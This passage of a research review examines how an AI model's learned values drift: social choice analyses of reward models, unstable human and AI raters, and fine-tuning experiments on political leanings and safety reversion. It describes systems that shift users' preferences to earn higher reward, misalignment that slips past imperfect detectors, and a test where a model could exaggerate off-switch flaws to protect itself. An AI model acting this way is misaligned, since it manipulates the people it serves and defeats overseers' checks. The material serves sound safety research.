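Ordinary training resembles their restricted case more than McKelvey's. It moves the model in small steps, often by comparing answers the model itself wrote, and usually nobody arranges the comparisons to steer it toward a particular outcome. A system updated by successive majorities should therefore mostly wander near the middle of its raters' opinions. This offers little protection if the commitment lies elsewhere, or if each round uses a different local pool of raters with a different middle. The limits on movement may also be weaker for language models, whose behaviour varies in far more than two ways. Feld and colleagues suspected that a cap on step size eventually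 stops all outward movement in two dimensions, but not in higher dimensions.

### What one reward model learns from raters who differ

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and train one reward model on them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's income or the instructions they received. They proved that, with hidden context, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of winning a comparison with another answer.

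Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, prove that ranking answers by their trained reward gives the same order as ranking them by their observed average win rate against other answers. Training adjusts each answer's reward until its predicted average win rate equals the observed one, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each answer any reward. Real reward models score all answers with the same parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less.

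Suppose 70% of raters prioritize accuracy and rank plain correction first, a hint second and agreement last. The other 30% prioritize comfort and rank a hint first, agreement second and plain correction last. Plain correction then wins 70% of its comparisons with either alternative. A hint wins 30% of its comparisons with plain correction and all of its comparisons with agreement, for an average of 65%.

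| Accuracy-minded raters | Plain correction | Hint | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

When the accuracy-minded share falls from 70% to 60%, hinting replaces plain correction as the response with the highest reward. Nobody has changed their mind, and most raters still prefer plain correction to either alternative. But to a developer comparing the two reward models, the shift would look like a change in people's values. To find the real cause, the developer could recalculate the later scores with the earlier mix of raters, which requires a record of who gave which rating. Asking the same people again would also help, although people don't always repeat their own judgements.

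The ranking can also depend on which answers are compared. If the developer adds a reworded version of agreement to the 70% case, hinting always beats that version too, so its score rises to 0.77, above plain correction's 0.70. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models easily produce such near-duplicates. In repeated training, where raters compare the latest model's answers, a change in what the model writes could therefore change the rewards even if the raters and their opinions stay the same.

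Some developers replace the raters' split on each pair of answers with a single majority label before training. Halpern and colleagues show that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Under this rule, plain correction ranks first at both 70% and 60%. Below 50%, it loses both contests and drops from first place to last. Majority labels therefore protect a commitment from small changes in the mix only until the majority changes.

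Borda counts also leave out how much a question matters to each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention them less. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grants and 20% gain 20 units, the average benefit is 3.2 units per user, but only 20% of comparisons favor including the information. No method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because they don't record the size of each gain or loss.

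Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on real data. Raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in one half of the dataset and the less harmful answer in the other, and the reward model couldn't see which instruction applied. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness half preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for one trained on both halves. Their alternative method, which predicts a range of scores for each answer, detected more unexplained disagreement in the combined data. One version, which judged answers by the low end of the range, reduced the rate to 13.4%. The experiment tested reward models rather than finished chatbots, but it shows that adding feedback about a different goal can weaken a preference that a commitment depends on.

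### When the system changes the people who judge it

In all these examples, the system's actions don't affect the raters' opinions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads to new states, and a reward for each step. The paper's Dynamic Reward version adds the person's cognitive state θ (theta), which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can change both the outside world and θ, and each θ has its own reward function.

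In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes the theories, so the first exposure earns −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later exposure at +100. Showing him the theories at every step earns a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. If doing nothing earns zero, a system that maximises total reward over three or more steps will convert Bob, even though he didn't want it to at the start.

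A developer can create this incentive simply by assuming that preferences are fixed. The developer writes down a single reward function without θ, but the clicks or ratings used as rewards come from whoever Bob is at the time. What training actually maximises is then

Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

where θt is Bob's cognitive state at step t, s is the state of the world and a is the system's action. If an action makes Bob easier to please, higher ratings follow, and training strengthens it like any other successful action. The system doesn't need a theory of Bob or a wish to change him.

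Carroll and colleagues proved that this incentive is quite general. They considered cases with two cognitive states, where one action moves the person permanently from the first to the second. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than without it, changing the person is optimal over a long enough period. Shortening the period doesn't reliably help. Clickbait earns clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not.

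They argue that standard training on human comparisons is closest to judging the whole interaction by the person's final preferences. A rater compares answers after reading them, so an answer that wins the rater over with flattery or a confident tone gets a higher rating. The assistant from earlier could affect its own ratings more slowly. If it agrees with people for months, they may come to expect agreement and rate corrections lower than they once did.

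Using the person's initial preferences instead can lock those preferences in. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system has a reason to keep him one, and to convert him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including one that permits only actions that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as doing nothing. Each objective either allowed undesirable influence or was so restrictive that the system's only option was often to do nothing.

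Good and bad influence can also have the same mathematical description. The numbers that describe Bob's conversion could also describe someone who hates exercise until a coach persuades them to take it up. Someone has to decide which changes are legitimate, just as they have to decide which changes to a model count as revisions. Carroll and colleagues' examples are deliberately simple and assume known preferences, so they prove that the incentive can exist but don't measure how often real systems act on it.

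### Repeated changes and imperfect checks

Developers should be able to limit drift from any of these causes by testing their models and correcting the problems they find, but this may fail if the tests are unreliable. In their Alignment Drift Hypothesis, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal propose that a system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even with continued selection for alignment, if the measures of alignment are fixed and unreliable. They imagine an agent whose growing memory keeps changing its values. Developers correct every change they detect, so the changes that remain are increasingly the ones their detectors miss.

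The first argument is an analogy with entropy. A warm pot in a cold room is in an unusually specific state, and random molecular motion spreads its heat until the pot and the room are the same temperature. Alignment to a detailed specification is also a specific state, so random changes to a model's weights or memory should tend to destroy it. A burner can keep the pot warm until the gas runs out. Selection can similarly preserve alignment, but it may also stop working eventually, because a model trained for long enough against a fixed reward model learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

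Clymer and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that hidden misalignment is also a very specific state. Developers would notice most kinds of misalignment, so the model would have to drift into a kind that stays hidden. The hypothesis therefore needs a reason why drift would favour hidden misalignment over alignment. They suggest a counting argument, in which many different goals could lead a model to appear aligned, while far fewer would make it actually aligned. As far as they knew, nobody had tested the empirical claims behind this argument.

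Value drift can go undetected by imperfect checks even when a system has no hidden goals. Suppose an assistant has 200 commitments and its developer tests 150 of them after every update, repairing any that fail. If each update has a 1% chance of breaking any given commitment, about 32 of the 50 untested ones will have broken after 100 updates, and the assistant will still pass every test. This assumes that the tests don't indirectly protect untested commitments and that broken ones don't recover by chance, so the real loss could be smaller.

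To see how fast drift might proceed, Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents that differed in how likely they were to drift and how easy they were to detect. Selection gradually removed the agents that drifted quickly, so the remaining ones took longer and longer to drift. Alignment fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of selection steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 lowered alignment about as much as going from 10 to 100. Much more misalignment built up before the rate levelled off when few of the starting agents were slow to drift.

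Their other toy model uses gradient descent on four parameters, including the model's alignment and a bias in the detector that measures it. A detector that reads a model's internal activity can become less accurate when training changes that activity. In a simplified version, let a be true alignment and b the detector's bias, so the detector reads a + b, and let training minimise ½(1 − a − b)². This loss has the same gradient for a and b, so each correction raises alignment and bias by equal amounts. If alignment falls from 1 to 0.8, training restores it only to 0.9 and raises the bias from 0 to 0.1. After five falls of 0.2, each followed by a correction, true alignment is 0.5, but the detector reads 1.

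A model might have to damage useful internal representations to fool the detector, which would make it worse at other tasks. When Clymer and colleagues represented this effect as a penalty on detector bias, alignment no longer fell to zero. Both of their toy models assume some pressure towards misalignment from the start, so they help to show when checks would fail to contain that pressure but aren't evidence that it exists.

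A small experiment on real models was inconclusive. Clymer and colleagues tested whether models become misaligned when nobody selects for alignment, using emails in which obeying the law conflicted with self-preservation. In one, a model had to choose between giving accurate advice about AI off-switches and exaggerating their problems to protect its freedom to operate. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed little drift. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, misalignment rose and then fell, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. They couldn't explain the difference between the models.

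Clymer and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is probably either false or harmless in practice. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that wasn't trained to be harmless or honest, still produced mostly benign reasoning. Most misbehaviour they had seen resembled characters from the pretraining data or behaviour that RL had directly rewarded, rather than goals that had arisen by chance. Even if drift occurs, developers may improve their detectors faster than new kinds of misalignment appear. Clymer and colleagues were less confident about more powerful systems, for which they thought the counting argument might become more plausible.

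## Surveys and judgement experiments: how stable human feedback is

The theory so far mostly assumes that each rater has a definite preference in each round of training. But raters can give different answers to the same question within a few days, so some of any change in feedback may come from people whose values haven't changed.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how stable people's moral judgements are by asking them which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. The researchers invited people to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average.

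Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new random order each time so that people wouldn't remember them. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four favoured each patient.

The results cover 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Depending on the case, they departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often on cases with more trade-offs. Someone who answered a case six times over three sessions by tossing a coin would depart from their own majority answer about 34% of the time, so the highest observed rate, 20%, is more than half the rate expected from guessing.

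### Response instability and model instability

Keswani and colleagues distinguish response instability, a change in someone's answer to the same case, from model instability, a change in the rule that best explains all their answers in a session. Suppose that on Monday Ana chooses the patient who would gain the most years of life, and on Thursday she chooses the one who has waited longest. If one patient leads on both counts in a repeated case, her answer stays the same even though her rule has changed. Ben's rule weighs all eight features the same way every day, but his answers can still change when a case is close.

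To measure model instability, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. They measured how much more often than chance the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 random comparisons. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Sixty answers give only a rough estimate of someone's rule, so a careless person with a fixed rule could also appear to change models. The two kinds of stability were indeed correlated (0.65). But constant carelessness wouldn't make agreement fall as the gap grew, so some of the instability probably came from real changes in how people decided.

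The researchers used entropy to distinguish simplified reasoning from random fluctuation. If p_k is feature k's share of the total influence on someone's choices, the entropy is −Σ p_k ln p_k. It is zero for a person who uses one feature and about 2.08 for a person who uses all eight equally. Among people who gave stable answers, entropy tended to fall over the sessions, which suggests they were simplifying their rule. Among people with unstable answers and unstable models, entropy stayed high while the importance of individual features changed a lot. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people either treated each case separately or answered partly at random.

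Someone who comes to rely on one feature may have worked out what matters most to them, or may be tired of weighing all eight. Their choices would be the same in either case, so choices alone can't show which happened. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend collecting people's reasons too, and leave open whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither.

Instability also made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both ways than for people who were stable in both. The gap was 5 points for a GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's choices together, which predicted every group less accurately than the individual networks did. More training could not remove all of this error. If someone randomly departs from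 their usual answer 20% of the time, even a perfect model of their rule will be wrong that often. But in three of four tests, the error for the least stable group also grew with the number of questions since training, which constant noise wouldn't explain.

The study was short, and most participants dropped out. People who finished all five sessions took just over eight days on average. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 33% completed at least three sessions and 11% completed all five. Those who stayed may have been more patient or consistent than most. The participants were also laypeople judging imaginary patients, and doctors making real decisions might behave differently.

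### Repeated ratings of AI systems

Ratings of chatbot answers also vary within days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Fixed preferences would produce the same rate if people departed from them at random 20% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). This calculation is rough because raters could also call a pair about equal. When they had first called one answer only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%).

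*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found much larger changes in two public datasets of human ratings. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Of 281 pairs of ratings of equivalent prompts, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such ratings don't express a settled preference, because people often form a view only when asked.

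These inconsistencies don't necessarily average out. In the dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The link between consistency and higher scores may be partly arithmetic, since someone who gives nearly everything a very high score has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, a developer who introduced stricter consistency checks between two rounds of training could change what the model learns about harm even if no rater changed their mind.

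### How rare problems change raters' standards

Raters' standards can also depend on what else they have seen. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The dots ranged from purple to blue, and half of the first 200 came from the blue half of that range. For one group, that share then fell in steps to 6%, where it stayed from the 351st dot onwards. By the end, these people were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. People who kept seeing equal numbers from each half didn't change their standard.

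The effect also appeared when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when the drop was sudden. It reversed when blue dots became more common. Asking people to stay consistent didn't prevent it, and offering $10 to the five most consistent people only reduced it.

In another of the seven experiments, 84 students acted as an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that would cause itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. Each experiment used between 21 and 91 Harvard students. The paper reports curves and regression coefficients but no single figure for how far standards moved.

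If raters of AI answers behave like this, success in removing one fault could weaken a commitment. Suppose a company asks raters to flag rude answers from its assistant. In the first month, 1,000 answers include 300 rude ones and 200 plain corrections of users' mistakes, which some raters find borderline. The raters flag every rude answer and a fifth of the corrections, 340 answers in all. Training then cuts the number of rude answers to 60, while the number of corrections stays the same. The flags in the next month depend on what has happened to the raters' standard:

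| Raters' standard | Rude answers flagged | Plain corrections flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Wider | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| Narrower | 40 | 0 | 40 |

With the wider standard, two thirds of the flags fall on corrections, so training on them would teach the assistant to stop correcting people. Flags would also have fallen by only 47%, although rude answers had fallen by 80%. These numbers are invented. Comparisons between two answers should be less vulnerable to this shift, because a rater can say which answer is ruder without deciding where rudeness begins.

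Standards can also become narrower. Studies of baggage screening and medical images have long found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) showed that the direction of the shift can depend on whether people learn the right answer after each judgement. As the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, the same people called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they received no answers, as in the original study, and fewer dots blue when they did. One explanation is that people without answers notice how often they say "no" and compensate, whereas people with answers notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms.

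The widening effect appears less reliable than the narrowing one. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), novices and medical professionals were asked to identify abnormal blood cells. As these cells became rarer, both groups became more reluctant to identify them when they were told the right answers. Without answers, their standards changed little or not at all. The paper's review of earlier work found widening more consistently for judgements with no clear standard, such as whether a dot is blue. Judging rudeness is probably closer to judging a dot's colour than to identifying cells.

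Narrowing also occurs among paid annotators, and models can learn it from their labels. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. Abnormal cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images. A third of the images people saw were test items, and people were shown the right answer after labelling each one. When 20% of the test items were also abnormal, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the abnormal cells in the unlabelled images. Making half the test items abnormal reduced these misses but increased false alarms. When 20% of the test items were abnormal, the pooled yes-or-no labels missed 28% of abnormal cells, and image classifiers trained on those labels missed 24%.

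Adding raters doesn't always help. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which only 10% of the cells were abnormal and individuals missed 51% of the abnormal ones. Majority votes missed even more, and the miss rate rose with the number of voters, because most people made the same mistake.

None of these experiments asked people to rate chatbot answers while bad answers became rarer. They suggest that raters who rarely learn whether they were right may start to flag more borderline answers, while raters who are often shown the correct ratings for test items may flag fewer. A developer could check this by giving raters the same borderline answers every month, without marking them as tests, and tracking how often they are flagged.

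### Whether AI judges do the same

Developers also use language models as raters, and earlier items in a conversation can influence the models' verdicts. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models to judge computer code, online comments and meals after a series of mostly positive or mostly negative verdicts. The earlier verdicts shifted the next one in the same direction by about five percentage points on average. Five earlier items had as much effect as 50, and the effect was about twice as large on items where a model was already uncertain.

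Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found the opposite pattern when three models each judged 30 research proposals in shuffled order. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. The other two models also became less likely to accept a proposal after accepting one, even after the analysis adjusted for differences in quality. The two studies differ in several ways (Temkit, for example, deliberately made the earlier verdicts one-sided), so a developer can't tell from them which effect to expect.

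Neither study made bad items gradually rarer. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, did this with a very small neural network, training it on correctly labelled examples as one of two categories became rare. On a test where that category was rare, the network recognised only 61% of its members and favoured the common category, the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found in people. The training labels were a form of feedback, so the result fits the narrowing seen in people who receive answers. It is weak evidence about a large language model that judges answers without being told whether it was right.

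Temkit recommends judging each item in a new conversation, which would prevent earlier items from influencing the verdict. A developer would still need to record the judge's exact version. Temkit notes that a provider can update the model behind a name without notice, so a change in scores may come from the judge rather than the model being judged.

### What repeated surveys can measure

Evidence covering days or weeks doesn't show how feedback has changed over several years. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used feedback datasets rarely include repeat ratings of the same answer by the same person, and often lack the dates needed to study changes over time. A developer who found that raters favoured gentler answers in 2026 than in 2024 might therefore be unable to tell whether opinions had changed or the mix of raters or answers was different.

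Repeating a survey with the same questions and a comparable group of people could measure the size of such a change. Individual answers may be unreliable, but independent random errors largely cancel out in a large group. If two surveys each questioned 1,000 randomly chosen people, chance alone would rarely change the share who preferred plain correction by more than about four or five percentage points. A fall from 70% to 55% would therefore be strong evidence that the group's answers had changed.

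The survey couldn't show whether the change was justified. Raters might have learned that blunt corrections discourage anxious patients from seeing a doctor, or they might have become used to an assistant that agrees with them. Either could explain the fall, so the company would need to ask raters why they changed their answers and judge whether their reasons were good enough to revise the commitment.

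## Training experiments: what later training does to values learned earlier

Researchers can avoid the uncertainties of real ratings by choosing the feedback themselves and measuring a model before and after training on it. The main results of these experiments seem to conflict. In some experiments the model keeps the values from its first fine-tuning, in others the latest training replaces them, and in still others further training returns the model to its behaviour before any fine-tuning. The results differ mostly because the experiments vary in training method, amount of data, and how much the preferred and rejected answers differ in the values they express.

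### Fine-tuning and ordinary preference data

Bhatia and colleagues applied their 550-question stance test to four base models, Llama-3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen-3 (4 and 8 billion). They first fine-tuned each model on either WildChat, with about 256,000 examples of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, with about 47,000 machine-written instructions and answers. The models learned political opinions from both datasets, though neither was designed to teach them.

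GPT-4o classified 72% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive of the topic. The smaller Llama model shifted toward the more common stance in each dataset after training on it. Training on WildChat produced the 0.38 rise in neutrality on immigration mentioned earlier, while training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions.

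The researchers then trained the models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two widely used collections of preference pairs, with about 61,000 pairs from each. They concluded that this caused minimal or no value drift, but their own results for UltraFeedback don't fully support that. The supportive share rose in every case:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
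| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

The 0.27 rise on climate is about 70% of the 0.38 change that the paper presents as a large effect of SFT. Ordinary preference data changed stances less than SFT did, but it lowered the neutral share in all nine cases, by 0.05 to 0.24.

### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the smaller changes to a low "value gap", meaning that the chosen and rejected answers in a pair usually express similar values. They measured the gap as the distance between the two answers' stance probabilities. Suppose the chosen answer has probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for support, neutrality and opposition, and the rejected answer has 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14, compared with 1.41 between a fully supportive answer and a fully opposed one. Most pairs in both datasets had very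 small gaps and differed mainly in length, tone or style.

Small gaps can still add up if most are in the same direction, which a distance doesn't show. If raters slightly preferred answers that engaged with a question over answers that avoided it, thousands of such pairs could reduce neutrality even if no pair contained a clear conflict of values. That might explain the climate result, but the experiment didn't test it.

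To widen the gap, the researchers had a larger Qwen model write one supportive and one opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the data the supportive answer was always the preferred one, and in the other the opposed answer was. The smaller Llama model, after SFT on WildChat, changed as follows:

| Topic and method | Rise in support when support was preferred | Rise in opposition when opposition was preferred |
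|---|---|---|
| Immigration, PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Immigration, DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Immigration, SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Abortion, PPO | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Abortion, DPO | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Abortion, SimPO | 0.43 | 0.00 |

According to the paper, DPO strengthens stances the model already leans towards and only partly reverses the others. That fits the immigration results, but on abortion DPO made a model that had almost never expressed opposition do so nearly every time. The contrast within the pairs also mattered far more than their number, since DPO on 9,453 high-contrast pairs changed the share of supportive responses on abortion 12 times as much as DPO on 61,000 ordinary pairs.

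The comparison between algorithms is less secure. DPO used a learning rate 20 times as high as PPO and SimPO did, so its larger effect may come partly from larger steps. PPO also didn't always preserve stances. In models first trained on Alpaca, it raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54 when opposed answers were preferred. The paper prints identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models, probably a copying error, so it's unclear which model the figure describes. Starting behaviour may explain the difference, because PPO can reward only answers that the model writes, and a model that mostly avoids taking sides seldom writes an opposed answer.

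### Replacing one leaning with another

Bhatia and colleagues compared two opposite sets of preferences, while Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the mixture in smaller steps. They took multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and kept those on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions that divided Democrats from Republicans, 156 that divided people by education, and 104 that divided evangelical Protestants from everyone else.

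The researchers made 25 reworded versions of half the questions and paired each version with one group's most common answer. For each pair of groups, they built eleven datasets in which the first group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They then trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in five ways: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order.

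On all five paths, the models exaggerated the majority view on questions covered in training. The main measure was the share of a model's answers that matched the first group, out of those that matched either group. On average, this share was usually about 12 percentage points further from an even split than it was in the training data. The largest possible average was 25 points, because agreement can't exceed 100%. On questions not covered in training, the models leaned in the same direction as the data, but usually less strongly.

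Some exaggeration is unsurprising when a test counts only a model's most likely answer. If 70% of the versions of each question have the Democratic answer, that answer will be the most likely one almost every time. But the exaggeration remained when the researchers compared full probabilities, and when they mixed in general training data. It was much weaker when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

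To test whether later training could remove a political leaning, Liu and colleagues used SFT to make eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B that ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then trained each version again on each of the eleven mixtures of Republican and Democratic answers. A second round of SFT produced an even split from every starting point when the final mixture was 40% to 60% Democratic. DPO on balanced data left each version close to where it began, and undoing an extreme leaning required a clear majority of opposing answers. With GRPO, some versions couldn't reach an even split on any mixture.

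The training objectives explain much of this. Suppose a model must choose between answers A and B, and a share p of the training examples favours A. SFT has its lowest loss when the model gives A with probability p, wherever it started. DPO's reference policy in this experiment was the model at the start of the DPO stage, and its loss is lowest when

new log-odds of A = reference log-odds of A + (1/β) ln(p/(1−p))

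With balanced data, p is 0.5 and the last term is zero, so DPO has no reason to change the model's leaning. At β = 0.1, the value used in the experiment, fully trained models would behave like this:

| Starting probability of A | After balanced SFT | After balanced DPO | Share favouring B that DPO needs for an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 51% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 55% |
| 99% | 50% | 99% | 61% |

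The calculation covers a single question and assumes that training reaches its optimum, so real runs may need larger majorities. It also shows that the learning rate can't be the whole explanation. SFT's learning rate was 40 times that of DPO and GRPO, which would have helped SFT overwrite earlier training, but even a very long run of balanced DPO would preserve the old leaning.

GRPO preserves a leaning in another way. For each question the model writes eight answers, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. A model that gives A with 99% probability will write A all eight times in 92% of groups (0.99^8). The eight answers then get the same score, so the model learns almost nothing from them, even if the data strongly favours B. This GRPO setup had no penalty for moving away from a reference policy, so such a penalty can't explain why the old leanings lasted.

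### Differences that ordinary answers don't reveal

Two models can give similar answers and still respond differently to attempts to change those answers. Liu and colleagues tried to change their Llama models' answers in five ways, including telling the model to choose the other party's answer, partly undoing the last training stage, and fine-tuning the model further on the other party's answers. The flip rate is the share of answers that switched to the other party's, out of those that had matched the model's favoured party. The table gives average flip rates for models with two training stages.

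| Leaning after first stage | Final leaning | Instruction to switch | Last stage partly removed | Further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 58% | 7% | 27% |
| Neutral | Democratic | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | Democratic | 2% | 59% | 37% |

The models that had changed from Republican to Democratic almost never followed the instruction to switch, but 59% of their Democratic answers flipped when the researchers scaled back the parameter changes from the last training stage. A developer who tested these models only with prompts would have judged them the most stable of the four groups. Among models trained in three stages, further fine-tuning flipped 83% of answers in those that had changed from Republican to Democratic, compared with 28% in those that had been Democratic throughout.

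Leanings also spread to other models through data that contained no opinions. For each pair of groups, the researchers chose Llama models with opposite leanings as teachers and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests, covering common sense, school and professional subjects, and mathematics. They then fine-tuned smaller models, the students, on those answers, a process called distillation. For every combination of teacher's training path, task, group pair and student model, the students' leanings differed in the same direction as their teachers'. The effect was largest when the teachers had trained with SFT and then GRPO. A developer could therefore pass on an old leaning while training a new model only on mathematics.

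### Returning to earlier behaviour

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuned behaviour is fragile because pretraining used so much more data. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it well, so they treat training as compressing several datasets at once. In their analysis, training on a small new dataset worsens the model's fit to each existing dataset roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as alignment, the fit to the alignment data would worsen about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They call this "elasticity", by analogy with two connected springs, where the weaker one stretches more under the same force.

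The theorem treats the datasets as if the model had trained on all of them together, so it doesn't account for which came last. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, which Ji and colleagues call its main limitation. Much of the argument therefore depends on their experiments.

In one experiment, researchers saved three successive copies of a model during supervised fine-tuning and collected answers from each. Training a later copy to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes large (0.227 against 0.323) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). This is weak evidence that models tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour, because the two losses come from predicting different texts, and one copy's answers may be easier to predict.

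The other, more informative experiment fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. It also repeated the procedure with positive and then negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but a small amount of unsafe data made them deteriorate faster, and they ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. The decline then slowed as the models neared their original behaviour. Both the early drop and the later slowdown were stronger in larger models, across a range of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

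Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the amount of pretraining data. SFT raises the probability of the words in its examples and lowers the probability of other words the model might have used there. They call the effect of the examples the driving force, and the effect of lowering the model's current predictions the rebound force. In the simplest version of their formula, where training on one word affects no other words, the rebound force is

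−sA + (1−s)B

Here s is the probability of desired behaviour, and A and B measure how concentrated desired and undesired behaviour, respectively, are in a few wordings. A and B are sums of squared probabilities, so one fixed wording gives 1 and four equally likely wordings give 0.25.

Suppose the assistant corrects mistaken users 90% of the time, and its agreeable answers have four equally likely wordings. If it always uses the same sentence to correct people, the force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25, or about −0.88. If its corrections also have four equally likely wordings, the force is −0.2. The force is therefore more than four times as strong when the corrections always use the same sentence. When A and B are equal, the force disappears at s = 0.5, whatever the model did after pretraining. In this simple case, rebound weakens any strong tendency and doesn't specifically pull the model back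 towards its pretrained behaviour.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Models trained to be safe quickly returned to their baseline when they were later trained on unsafe answers, however long the safety training had lasted. Similarly, a few steps of training on harmless data removed most of the misbehaviour from models trained to misbehave. Safety faded faster if the safe answers had followed a fixed template than if they had varied in style, even when the later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

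Reversing a model's training didn't erase all trace of it. The researchers trained models on one behaviour, reversed it until their scores were close to the baseline, and then trained them on the behaviour again. Models with longer initial training relearned it faster, although all started the last stage with similar scores. The same thing happened with safe answers, positive and negative reviews, and misbehaviour. A developer may therefore be able to restore a lost commitment with little training, but a fault that seems fixed may also return after very little bad training.

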